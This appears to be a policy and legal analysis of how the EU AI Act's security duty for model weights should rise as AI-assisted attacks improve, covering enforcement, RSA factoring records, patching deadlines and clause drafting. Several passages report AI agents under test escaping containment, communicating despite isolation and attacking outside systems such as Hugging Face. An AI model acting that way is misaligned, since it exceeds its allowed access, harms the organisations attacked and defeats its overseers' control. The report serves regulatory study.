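The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks, and have models withdrawn or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says it prefers to start with talks with providers and can use these formal powers if talks are not enough.

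The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the main aim was to learn how companies prevent people or AI from stealing the model. She did not name the companies. Her statement indicates that the protection of weights was among the first subjects the AI Office examined.

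Much of the attention then shifted to incidents in the summer, when AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' report that the AI Office considered these insufficient.

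The incidents bear on one of the Code's security measures, although they were not thefts of weights. Appendix 4 prescribes barriers to stop a model from copying its own weights, and a model that breaks out of its test environment has defeated a barrier of that kind. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment and about the changes they had since made to their security practices. Independent experts on the Act's scientific panel contributed questions.

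Lawyers quoted in the press dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The dispute matters for weights because a company's most valuable model is often one it has not yet released. Signatories have promised to protect such a model, but the AI Office can fine them only for breaking the Act.

Recital 115 supports a duty before release because it calls for protection, where appropriate, "along the entire model lifecycle", but a recital cannot override an article. A better argument is that a company may be using an unreleased model for more than research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. For example, a company that uses an unreleased model to run a service for European customers will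 struggle to describe that as testing. It is harder to argue that the exclusion for research and testing doesn't apply to a model that only the company's researchers have used.

The AI Office also has limited capacity to check what providers tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could be especially useful for security, because an engineer may know about a copy of the weights that no document mentions. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

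As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not seem to have announced any fine or recall under Article 55, and it has not published a decision on what level of security is adequate for weights. Providers know from its requests which subjects it cares about, but they do not yet have an equivalent of the British and French decisions that show what regulators expect under the GDPR.

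## Whether the duty rises as attacks improve

As attackers improve, a company that leaves its security unchanged can fall below its legal duty. A measure may stop working. It may still work, but the risk may grow enough to justify the cost of extra protection. Or a supplier may release a better defence, which becomes the new benchmark.

Whether the duty rises as attacks improve depends on the clause's wording. A "state of the art" standard changes when the measures on the market change, while a standard of "appropriate to the risk" or "adequate" rises when attackers become more capable, more numerous or more interested. Article 32 of the GDPR uses both kinds of wording, but the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 of the AI Act uses only "adequate".

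### How better attacks change the duty

Old RSA encryption keys are an example of a security measure that stopped working. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number, which means finding the two primes whose product it is. Longer numbers, measured in bits, make stronger keys. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) reports that the Netscape browser of March 1999 trusted a 512-bit key belonging to a company that vouched for the identity of websites. Later that year, researchers factored another 512-bit number. After that, nobody could rely on 512-bit keys, whatever else was on the market, and a duty to provide appropriate security would have required longer keys. Netscape removed the company's key in 2002.

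A growing risk can require a business to do more even if the state of the art stays the same, because each security measure then avoids more harm for the same cost. For the psychotherapy clinic, day-and-night monitoring cost €25,000 a year and avoided only €2,000 of harm. If AI tools made break-ins 12.5 times as likely, the same monitoring would avoid €25,000 of harm, exactly what it costs. The joinery would also have to do more, because encrypting its messages, at €1,088 a year, would avoid €2,000 of harm instead of €160.

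A new defence can raise the duty even if attacks do not improve. For example, when Django raised its default for password hashing to 100,000 iterations in 2017, a company using 10,000 had weaker hashing than a free alternative offered.

### When nobody sells a defence

The difference between the two benchmarks matters most when attacks improve and no defence exists.

| What happens | Duty to use available measures | Duty to keep risk acceptable |
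|---|---|---|
| Attacks improve and an affordable defence is on sale | Rises: the company has to adopt it or something as good | Rises, but the company may cut the risk in another way |
| Attacks improve and nobody sells a defence | Stays the same | Rises: the company has to put less at risk, or stop |
| A better defence comes on sale and attacks stay the same | Rises if the defence is worth its cost | Stays the same if the risk was already acceptable |
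| Thieves have less to gain, or could do less harm | Falls, because less protection is proportionate | Falls |

Suppose attackers learn to read model weights from a certain type of chip while the model is running, and the manufacturer needs 18 months to design a replacement. A provider that uses the best chips on sale would still satisfy a clause that requires only available measures, even though its weights are now easy to steal. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code of Practice, which allows development to continue only if the risk is acceptable, the provider would have to find another way to protect the weights or stop using the model.

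Both rules have drawbacks. The clause about available measures requires nothing extra when the danger is greatest. The rule about acceptable risk can shut down a careful company because of a flaw in someone else's product, while a competitor not subject to the rule keeps operating.

The GDPR falls between the two. Article 32 takes the state of the art and cost into account, but security must still suit the risk. Under Article 36, a controller must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing that would remain high-risk despite the available safeguards, and the authority can prohibit it. Article 35 requires the controller to review its impact assessment when the risk changes, so a controller could have to return to the authority years after it started processing if a new kind of attack emerges.

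### How the duty can fall

To some extent, security duties can rise but not fall, because attackers seldom forget a technique and suppliers seldom withdraw a good defence without replacing it. But the duty also depends on what a thief would gain and what harm the theft would cause.

Suppose a company guards a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and another developer then publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download. Stealing the guarded model would add little to the danger, so less protection would be adequate. The exemption in the Code would not apply, because it covers only models inferior to a downloadable one. But the company could reasonably revise its Security Goal, since a government or criminal group would have much less reason to attempt an expensive theft. If somebody could extract personal data from the weights, the company's duty under the GDPR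 would not fall, because the other developer's model does not contain the same people's data.

The duty can also stop requiring a particular measure. For years companies made their staff change passwords every few months. In 2017 NIST advised against routine changes, partly because people respond by choosing weaker passwords. A company that stopped requiring routine changes after that did not lower its security.

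### What slows the rise

Cost and availability limit the duty itself. If the only effective defence is far too expensive for the risk, or exists only in a laboratory, a company that lacks it has not breached a clause that takes those factors into account. When standards and enforcement are slow, the duty has still risen, but nobody has yet written down the new level or checked who meets it. If a company waits for a standard to mention a measure, a court may later judge the company by what was on the market at the time.

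Usable AI tools are currently more available to attackers than to defenders. In Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, David Chismon of the NCSC warns that autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A tool that succeeds against only one company in ten is still useful to an attacker, but a defence that fails one time in ten may not be fit for practical use, in which case it isn't state of the art in the German sense.

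Old equipment is another obstacle. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* quotes an NCSC official as saying "We can't patch everything," and he expected system design to matter more as a result. A hospital whose scanner can no longer receive updates still has to meet its duty. It may have to put the scanner on a separate network, a measure that has long been available.

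### What €1 million buys an attacker

The Code of Practice describes the weakest outside attacker that providers must plan for, and part of that description is a budget of up to €1 million. The budget stays the same as hacking tools improve, but an attacker can do more with it.

Suppose a day of expert work costs €1,000, so an attacker with €1 million can pay ten people for 100 working days, or about five months. A company's specialists estimate that stealing its weights would take 1,500 days of work and cost €1.5 million, 50% more than the attacker can spend. AI tools then speed up 80% of the work, such as searching software for flaws. The other 20%, such as winning an employee's trust or getting into a building, takes as long as before.

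If the tools make the first kind of work ten times as fast, the attack costs €1.5 million × (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10), or €420,000. To keep the cost at €1.5 million, the company's security would have to take more work to defeat. The last column of the table gives the total work needed, measured at the old pace and with the same mix of tasks.

| Speed-up of the work that AI can do | Cost of the attack | Days of work needed to keep the cost at €1.5 million |
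|---|---|---|
| None | €1,500,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 times | €900,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 times | €540,000 | 4,167 |
| 10 times | €420,000 | 5,357 |
| No limit | €300,000 | 7,500 |

A doubling is enough to bring the attack within the budget. The company then no longer meets its Security Goal, even though neither its security nor the Code's wording has changed.

The speed-up also changes which defences are most worth adding. At a tenfold speed-up, the company has to make the attack €1,080,000 more expensive to restore its margin. An extra day of work that AI can do now costs the attacker only €100, so the company would need to add 10,800 such days, but only 1,080 days of work that AI cannot speed up. Requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opens a server therefore becomes more valuable compared with another layer of software. A cap on outgoing data does too, because an attacker cannot shorten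 a 250-day transfer by using more agents.

The numbers are invented, and no specialist could estimate the work in a real attack so precisely. The table also leaves out the price of the AI tools and any response by the company. If the company used similar tools to find and repair its own flaws, an attack would take more work again. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, thinks the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers do this, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

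The Security Goal also has to cover the attackers a provider should expect, so a provider would have a weak case for reading the Code as meaning ten professionals with the tools of July 2025, when the experts finished drafting it. A provider would also struggle to argue that ordinary criminals will not have good AI tools for a long time. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency has warned that capable models are rapidly becoming cheaper, and that it is "no longer safe" to assume attackers will be many months behind.

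### The RSA records of September

Progress in attacks on RSA is unusually easy to measure, because anyone can check a factored number by multiplying its factors. The record for an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026, as Gudipati noted the next day in *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). On 19 September, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with help from Anthropic's model Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026).

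*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing. That is roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously. At an assumed rental price of €2 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost about €526,000, which the attacker in the Code of Practice could afford.

The factoring records still changed almost nobody's legal duty, because defenders had already moved to longer keys. Websites gave up 1,024-bit keys more than ten years ago, according to McPherrin, and now use at least 2,048 bits. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key, and the same formula gives about 110 bits for a 2,048-bit key. Each extra bit of symmetric strength doubles the work, so breaking a 2,048-bit key would take tens of billions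 of times as much computing as breaking an 862-bit one.

The affected companies still have 1,024-bit keys in old equipment. They were below the state of the art well before September, but could argue that the risk was too small to justify replacing it. Breaking a 1,024-bit key takes very roughly 30 times as much computing as breaking an 896-bit one, or about €16 million at the same rental price. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found ways to make attacks on such keys cheaper in November, although keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. A company protecting something that a government might want can no longer dismiss the risk.

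After the 1999 attack, Netscape took about three years to remove the broken key, but websites stopped using 1,024-bit keys more than a decade before anyone was known to have factored one. McPherrin points out that web certificates had no minimum requirements in the early days. Browser makers and certificate companies later agreed on minimum key lengths and dates for retiring the old ones. These minimums and dates did not come from the phrase "state of the art" alone, which was much easier to apply once a recognised body had set a date.

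### The warning about encryption in December

On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies said AI companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. An executive order earlier in the year had already brought the deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

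NIST has already published post-quantum standards, so a defence exists in this case. A European company that handles long-lived secrets should treat 2 December as a reason to bring its next review forward. But it cannot weigh the new risk precisely, because the details are not public. Horne asked organisations with sensitive data to move faster but recommended "a measured approach" for most users. A judge looking back at December 2026 could fairly expect a company to have listed where it used the old methods and planned their replacement, but it would be unreasonable to expect every company to have replaced them within weeks.

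Developers of frontier models may be expected to do more. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems done sooner. The Code of Practice defines best practice by what providers of these models accept, so a commitment from two leading providers helps show what best practice is. But these two found the weaknesses and know more about them than their competitors do, so a competitor could argue that it lacked the information to justify moving so quickly. That argument will weaken as details become public.

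Anthropic separately published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new NIST standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs a large quantum computer and, at present, vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical. The group still recommends moving to the new standards, but at the highest security level each application can support and in a form that makes them quick to replace. A company that builds the new encryption permanently into a device could therefore meet the state of the art when it sells the device but be unable to keep up with it afterwards.

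### Software flaws and patching times

The number of known software flaws has risen sharply. More than 40,000 received an official identifier in 2025, of which attackers were newly found to be exploiting about 400, according to figures from the NCSC in Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. By mid-November 2026 the year's total had passed 100,000, the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck, whose data Clubic used, attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share exploited has stayed near 1.4%. (VulnCheck counts exploited flaws differently from the catalogue behind the 2025 figure.)

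At a steady share of 1.4%, attackers use 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with under 700 when the total was less than half that size. The number of flaws they use has therefore roughly doubled. A company needs to identify the dangerous flaws before attackers do, but the increase alone does not require it to patch twice as fast.

Organisations have less time to fix flaws than they used to. *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026), from the German email provider mailbox, reports that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from just under two months a year ago to eight days in mid-2026. Paubox, an American company that sells secure email, reports that organisations took a median of 43 days in 2025 to fix a flaw already known to be under attack. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, and both companies benefit when customers worry about security. But if the figures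 are even roughly right, an organisation that takes 43 days would have been fast enough for the average flaw a year ago, and now takes more than five times too long. The 14 days that Cyber Essentials allows for critical updates would also be too long for the average flaw.

The clearest official response came from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, which issued a directive on patching on 10 June 2026. The agency noted that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack (CISA, 2026). Federal agencies now have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). A 2019 directive had allowed 15 days for critical flaws on systems exposed to the internet.

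The same directive relaxed other deadlines, so CISA responded to faster attacks by demanding quicker fixes for a few flaws and allowing more time for most. Agencies may wait until the next major upgrade to fix flaws that are not exposed, not known to be under attack and not easy to exploit automatically. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day category and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade.

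CISA based the three-day figure on what defenders can do. Asked whether the deadline was realistic, an official said that CISA wanted one that agencies could meet, and so had not chosen 24 hours. Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA) had warned in April, in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), that AI could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack from months to hours. A deadline based only on the speed of attacks might have been too short for anyone to meet.

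The directive does not bind European companies or directly bind American contractors, but its requirements spread through purchasing. CISA told agencies to review their contracts with suppliers, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's alert. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. Many of those cloud companies also have European customers. A claimant in Europe could soon argue that three-day patching is demonstrably available, at least to large cloud providers. A company that took six weeks would then need a better defence than claiming that three-day patching is impossible.

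European and British authorities have been slower to specify new numbers. In its *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026), the BSI raised its description of the German situation from "tense" to "tense to critical" because of AI and a 48% rise in attacks that exploit software flaws. It also criticised organisations for overestimating their resilience and being slow to adopt even basic measures. Firms told the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, that AI was finding flaws faster than they could respond. The FCA said its paper introduces no new rules, guidance or expectations.

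### Attacks by AI agents

Security agencies mostly tell organisations to do familiar things faster and more thoroughly. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. But according to Martin, none of the weaknesses the agency saw attackers exploit were new, and established practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) describes a campaign in which a hacking group used AI agents against hundreds of organisations. In some cases the agents chose a target and gained privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. People still chose the objectives and supervised the operation. For comparison, the attacker who broke into Capita in 2023 took about four and a half hours to get from one device to a powerful administrator account. The agents did more in less time, but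 it matters more that a group can now do this to hundreds of organisations at once.

Some of the Canadian advice is demanding. It asks organisations to require a phishing-resistant second login factor for administrators and remote access, which rules out codes sent by text message. It also asks them to practise for incidents that unfold within hours and to decide in advance who may disconnect a system. None of these measures is new, but official advice dated October 2026 makes it easier to prove that a company should have known about them. A regulator investigating a breach in 2027 will probably cite advice like this.

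AI agents have also broken into outside systems during tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its models entered real systems after a configuration error connected the tests to the internet.

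Nobody stole weights in these incidents, and the agents were working on hacking exercises, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often a model would try such a thing during ordinary work. But they change what a developer can claim not to have foreseen. The Code of Practice already counts models among the insiders that a provider must guard against, though before July a company might have given that risk little attention. Disconnecting a computer is one of the oldest security measures, but a company that runs similar tests in 2027 without checking that they are really cut off from the internet will not be able to claim that it didn't foresee the risk.

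### Three views of the clause

One argument that a state of the art clause raises duties by itself is that the law applies before anybody enforces it. The ICO dated Capita's infringement from less than four months after the NCSC published its advice on administrator accounts. In the 23andMe case, it demanded more than most of the industry was doing. Nobody had to amend the GDPR for three-day patching or post-quantum encryption to become relevant evidence in a European court. Because the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate, a company that stops following developments bears the risk of unclear evidence.

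The view that the clause lags behind practice is based on what authorities have punished so far. Most of the measures missing in the British and French cases had been official advice for years. Practice also seems to respond little to the rising threat. According to Paubox, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. If the legal duty rose with each new attack and companies took it seriously, that figure should have gone up.

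Others may think the wording is too vague to do either reliably. German courts have disagreed about whether Article 32 requires end-to-end encryption for email, and nobody has decided what "adequate" means for model weights. In response to the same news in December, the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate", while the NCSC advised most users to take a measured approach. Both recommendations were sensible for their audiences, but a company that falls between those audiences would struggle to work out from the words "state of the art" when it had to act.

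For ordinary measures, such as a second login factor, the record so far fits the second view best. The law may demand more, but companies have mainly been penalized for ignoring old advice. Vagueness is the greater problem for model weights, because there are few companies to compare, little public information about their security and no decided cases. The 2026 evidence gives the first view some support, mostly where an official body has attached a date or a number to a general concern.

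### What evidence would decide between them

The simplest way to tell whether the duty is rising is to track the age of the advice that authorities rely on. In the British and French cases, that advice was between one and eight years old at the time of the breach. Those investigations took at least 15 months, so decisions on breaches after June 2026 should start to appear in late 2027. The duty is rising with the attacks if authorities then fault companies for taking two weeks to deal with a flaw that attackers were using within days, and lagging behind if they still fault only companies that took many months.

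Vagueness requires a different test. Researchers could give technical staff at several data protection authorities the same file on a breach, with the outcome removed, and ask each whether the security was appropriate. Wide disagreement would support the third view. There is little evidence so far besides the 23andMe breach, where authorities in more than one country reached similar conclusions, but they all knew the outcome.

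Researchers could use the uneven adoption of NIS2 to test whether such laws change behaviour at all. Belgium's law applied from October 2024, while Ireland and Spain had not finished theirs by March 2026. Researchers can often tell from outside which version of a program an internet-facing server is running, so they could compare how quickly similar electricity suppliers in these countries installed urgent patches. Faster patching in Belgium would suggest that the law has an effect, but it would not show whether the state of the art clause or the threat of fines and inspections caused it. Researchers might be able to separate the two by comparing companies in Germany, where the wording is stricter, with companies in countries that have similar penalties but copied the directive's "taking into account".

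## How to write a weight-security clause that stays current

European security clauses mostly protect data, networks or products in general. Drafters of a law or international agreement specifically for model weights can choose what makes the security duty change and who decides that it has changed. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Sample wording | What makes it move | Who decides | How it fails |
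|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare clause | "A developer shall protect model weights against theft, taking into account the state of the art." | Better defences come on sale | The developer, then a regulator or judge, usually after a theft | Nobody knows the level in advance, and it stands still if attacks improve but defences don't |
| Named attacker | "A developer shall protect model weights so that ten experienced professionals with €1 million, six months and the best tools then obtainable would be unlikely to steal them." | Attackers get better tools | The developer and its testers, then the regulator | Compliance is very hard to prove, and the text may name the wrong attacker |
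| Fixed levels with scheduled review | "A developer shall meet Level 3 in Annex I. The Minister shall review Annex I every 12 months." | The minister revises the annex | The minister, within limits set by the legislature | Reviews come late and the annex goes out of date |
| Empowered body | "A developer shall meet the requirements that the Authority has declared current, from the date in the declaration." | The authority issues a new declaration | The authority's experts | The authority lacks staff or information, or relies too much on the companies it supervises |

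A drafter who chooses the bare clause should at least define "state of the art". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the definition that the European Commission uses when it asks the European standards bodies for AI standards: a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time" that "is accepted as good practice in technology". Under this definition, the state of the art need not include research that is still experimental. For weights, this would be a modest duty, because only a handful of companies hold the most capable models, and what they already do would largely determine what counts as good practice. A drafter who wants a stricter duty could write "the most effective measures that are available and suited to practical use, whether or not other developers use them".

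In the second design, a developer can't argue that it only has to resist the tools that existed when the law passed, because the clause says "then obtainable". Proving compliance is harder. A developer can hire a team to attack its systems, but somebody has to decide how many attempts are enough. Martino Lena points out that providers make such choices, including when to stop testing, without having to disclose them. A law could fix the number of tests a year and let an independent tester choose the methods.

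RAND defines each of its five security levels mainly by the attacker it should stop. Although the levels look like a ready-made annex for the third design, a law that requires "Level 3" without further detail is therefore a named-attacker clause. If the annex lists controls instead, the list will become outdated, and a company could implement every control and still have weights that are easy to steal. The drafter has to specify whether the attacker definition or the list of controls prevails when they conflict.

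The fourth design can be updated fastest, but a legislature cannot delegate everything. EU law and the German constitution both require the legislature to settle the essential elements itself. The statute would have to specify whom it binds, what the protection is for and how far the authority's power extends.

### The precedent in industrial-emissions law

European environmental law has long combined scheduled reviews with an official body that declares the current level. Large factories need a permit that reflects the "best available techniques" for their industry.

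The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), as amended, defines "best available techniques" as the "most effective and advanced stage" of development that is suitable in practice as a basis for permit limits. It also defines each word. "Techniques" include a plant's technology and the way the plant is designed, run and closed. "Available" techniques must be ready for use across the industry on viable economic and technical terms, even if nobody in the EU uses them yet. The "best" are the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole, including human health. The directive classes promising techniques that nobody has yet developed commercially separately, as "emerging techniques".

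The Commission keeps the level current in four steps:

1. It collects data on how plants perform from member states, industry, environmental groups and the EU's chemicals agency. This may take up to four years for each industry.
2. A technical working group prepares a reference document, and a forum of the same interests gives its opinion within six months of the group's last meeting.
3. The Commission adopts the document's conclusions, after a committee procedure involving the member states. They include the range of emissions that a plant using the best techniques should achieve.
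4. National authorities reconsider the permits of the plants concerned. Within four years of the conclusions' publication, they have to update the permits where necessary and make sure that the plants comply.

The directive's goal is a review of each document every eight years. If a technique reaches the market just after one review, the next could be eight years away, and plants could then take another four years to match it. The delay could therefore reach 12 years even if everyone is on time, and they have not always been. According to an older overview by EU Monitor, the Commission had updated only 13 of the 31 reference documents under the 2010 directive.

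Authorities do not always have to wait. They may set stricter conditions than the conclusions require, and if no conclusions cover a process, they determine the best techniques themselves after consulting the operator. If a plant using the best techniques would still breach an environmental quality standard, such as a legal limit on air pollution, its permit must require additional measures.

Two features would work well for weights. First, authorities base emission limits on the best techniques but are not allowed to prescribe a particular one, so operators can choose how to meet the limits. Second, the backstop prevents a duty based on available measures from staying the same when those measures leave too much danger.

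The timetable would be too slow for model weights, because a stolen model could lose most of its value long before 12 years. Security is also harder to measure than current emissions, which an inspector can check by putting a sensor in a chimney. No instrument measures how likely weights are to be stolen, so an authority would have to rely on partial evidence, such as how quickly a company detects a simulated theft.

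### Ilva and the cost of extensions

A plant can fail to meet a standard long after officials have put it in writing. The Ilva steelworks in Taranto, in southern Italy, employed about 11,000 people. In 2012 its permit included measures to reduce pollution, and a judge ordered its plant and equipment seized. The government responded with a decree that declared the steelworks a facility of "strategic national importance" and let production continue.

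In her 2023 opinion in *Ilva and Others* (case C-626/22), Advocate General Kokott traced the extensions that followed. The deadline for completing the measures moved from 3 August 2016 to 30 June 2017, then to 30 September 2017, and then to 23 August 2023. A 2015 decree also treated the environmental plan as implemented if the operator had met 80% of the requirements due by 31 July that year. A similar rule for model weights would be dangerous, because a thief needs only one gap, as the attack on Advanced showed.

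Residents sued in Milan, and the court there referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the Court's *Advocate General Kokott comments on the Ilva steelworks in southern Italy* (2023), Kokott thought that only special circumstances, such as a new Commission decision on the best techniques, could justify a postponement. This is a sensible exception, since an operator halfway through installing one technique may need time to switch to another.

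On 25 June 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a state may not keep extending the deadline when a plant poses serious and significant threats to the environment and human health, and that the plant must stop operating (*The operation of the Ilva steelworks must be suspended if it poses…*, 2024). The Court left the Milan judges to decide whether the threats in Taranto were that serious.

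The furnaces kept running for more than two years after the judgment. The first Milan order relied on the EU ruling and required a halt on 24 August 2026 unless the companies obtained short, firm deadlines, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Milan Court Sets Aug. 24, 2026 Deadline to Halt Ex‑Ilva Hot Area*. In July, the appeal court ordered the "hot area", which includes the blast furnaces, to halt within 90 days and stay shut until all remaining asbestos is removed (il Giornale's *Ex Ilva, i giudici confermano il blocco dell'area a caldo* (2026)). Italy's highest court upheld the shutdown on 29 October, calling the earlier ruling "correct and reasonable", according to Reuters' *Italy's top court upholds shutdown of former Ilva steelworks* (2026).

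Sky TG24's *Ex Ilva, tutti gli impianti dell'area a caldo sono stati spenti* (2026) reports that by 6 November everything in the hot area was off and the operator had applied for wage support for 8,600 workers. The appeal court's order concerned asbestos, so the shutdown did not simply follow from the missed permit deadlines, but it came 14 years after the first special decree.

The Italian government and parliament kept changing the deadlines, so faster technical reviews would not have prevented this delay. A frontier AI developer could easily gain the same protection. If it employed thousands of people and supplied a model that hospitals and ministries relied on, a government would be reluctant to make it stop operating, however weak its security. A drafter should therefore limit extensions in advance and specify what the developer must do during them. In an international agreement, the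 developer's home government should not be able to grant an extension on its own.

### The proposal by Eder and colleagues

For advanced AI, nobody yet publishes anything like the reference documents that factories have. The EU's Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art methods for tasks such as evaluating models, but nobody has specified how to decide which methods qualify. The policy memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 29 April 2026) proposes that the wider expert community, including academics and civil society, should decide, because otherwise the companies that have to meet the standard would also set it.

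Under the proposal, a measure must be available, proportionate and verifiable. These criteria are hard to apply to weight security measures, such as a newly invented alarm that detects somebody copying weights very slowly from servers in use.

**Availability** means that providers can feasibly adopt the measure. The Future Society, the think tank that co-wrote the memo, says in its summary *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) that a provider may disclose only part of a method if sharing it would create a security risk or make it less effective. This applies to the alarm, because a thief who knew what triggered it could avoid it by copying more slowly. But competitors who learn only that the alarm exists may be unable to build one, in which case it is available to only one company.

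The authority could borrow an approach from emissions law by publishing the required result and leaving the method open. For example, it could require a company to detect the copying of 1% of its weights within a day. A company that could not achieve this could receive details of a method in confidence. A thief could still learn something from the published result, so the authority might have to keep the exact threshold confidential too.

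**Proportionality** requires a measure to offer the best balance between effectiveness and burden, with more demanding measures justified where risks are uncertain or elevated. For the weights of the most capable models, the risk is nearly always both, so the more demanding measures could become standard. The criterion also makes cost part of the definition of the state of the art, whereas Schmitz keeps the two separate. A drafter who adopts it should not list cost again elsewhere in the clause, or companies could use the same expense twice to argue for less protection.

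**Verifiability** means that independent people can check the claim using documented methods and reproducible test results. The inventor of the alarm could not publish everything about it, but could let an outside team try to evade it. A second team could repeat the test at another company. The criterion can therefore work for security even when some details must stay secret, provided that there are enough testers who do not depend on the developers for work.

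The proposed process also has three steps. First, somebody monitors where current measures are inadequate. Second, anyone, from a provider to a university, can develop a measure to fill a gap and send the AI Office evidence for it. Third, the AI Office assesses the measure, with help from the AI Act's scientific panel if necessary, and announces any change. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and its main tasks include warning of systemic risks and advising on evaluation methods. To judge claims about weight security, it would also need people who have defended large networks.

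Developers would have mixed motives for taking part. A company that already uses an expensive defence gains if the AI Office requires its competitors to buy one too, while a company that has found a good defence but not yet paid to install it has a reason not to mention it. Security vendors have a similar interest in what the TeleTrusT guide recommends. The AI Office could reduce the problem by requiring developers to disclose every serious defence they have tested, including those they rejected.

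Eder and colleagues also want the AI Office to keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. Attackers would have reason to steal a complete register for weights, since it would show them which defenses to expect and, by omission, which attacks nobody defends against. The register should therefore not record which company uses which measure.

In emissions law, the Commission usually anonymises confidential data before sharing them with industry or environmental groups. Anonymising would offer little protection here. The chairs of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have to follow it, and with so few, specialists could often guess which company an anonymous description came from.

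A register entry on weights would not automatically change anyone's duty under the Code, because the Code's security commitment does not refer to the state of the art. A drafter who wanted the register to be binding would have to say so, which is the fourth design.

### Revising the Code of Practice

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The experts finished the Code in July 2025, so the first review is due by July 2027. The AI Office may propose a quicker procedure for later updates, and it can issue guidance between updates.

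The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had recommended something similar in a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They suggested regular updates, such as every two years, with input from independent experts but less work than the original nine-month drafting. They also wanted the AI Office to be able to make emergency updates, effective immediately, in very rare cases. To keep up with developments, they recommended a technical foresight unit and 100 staff for the AI Safety unit.

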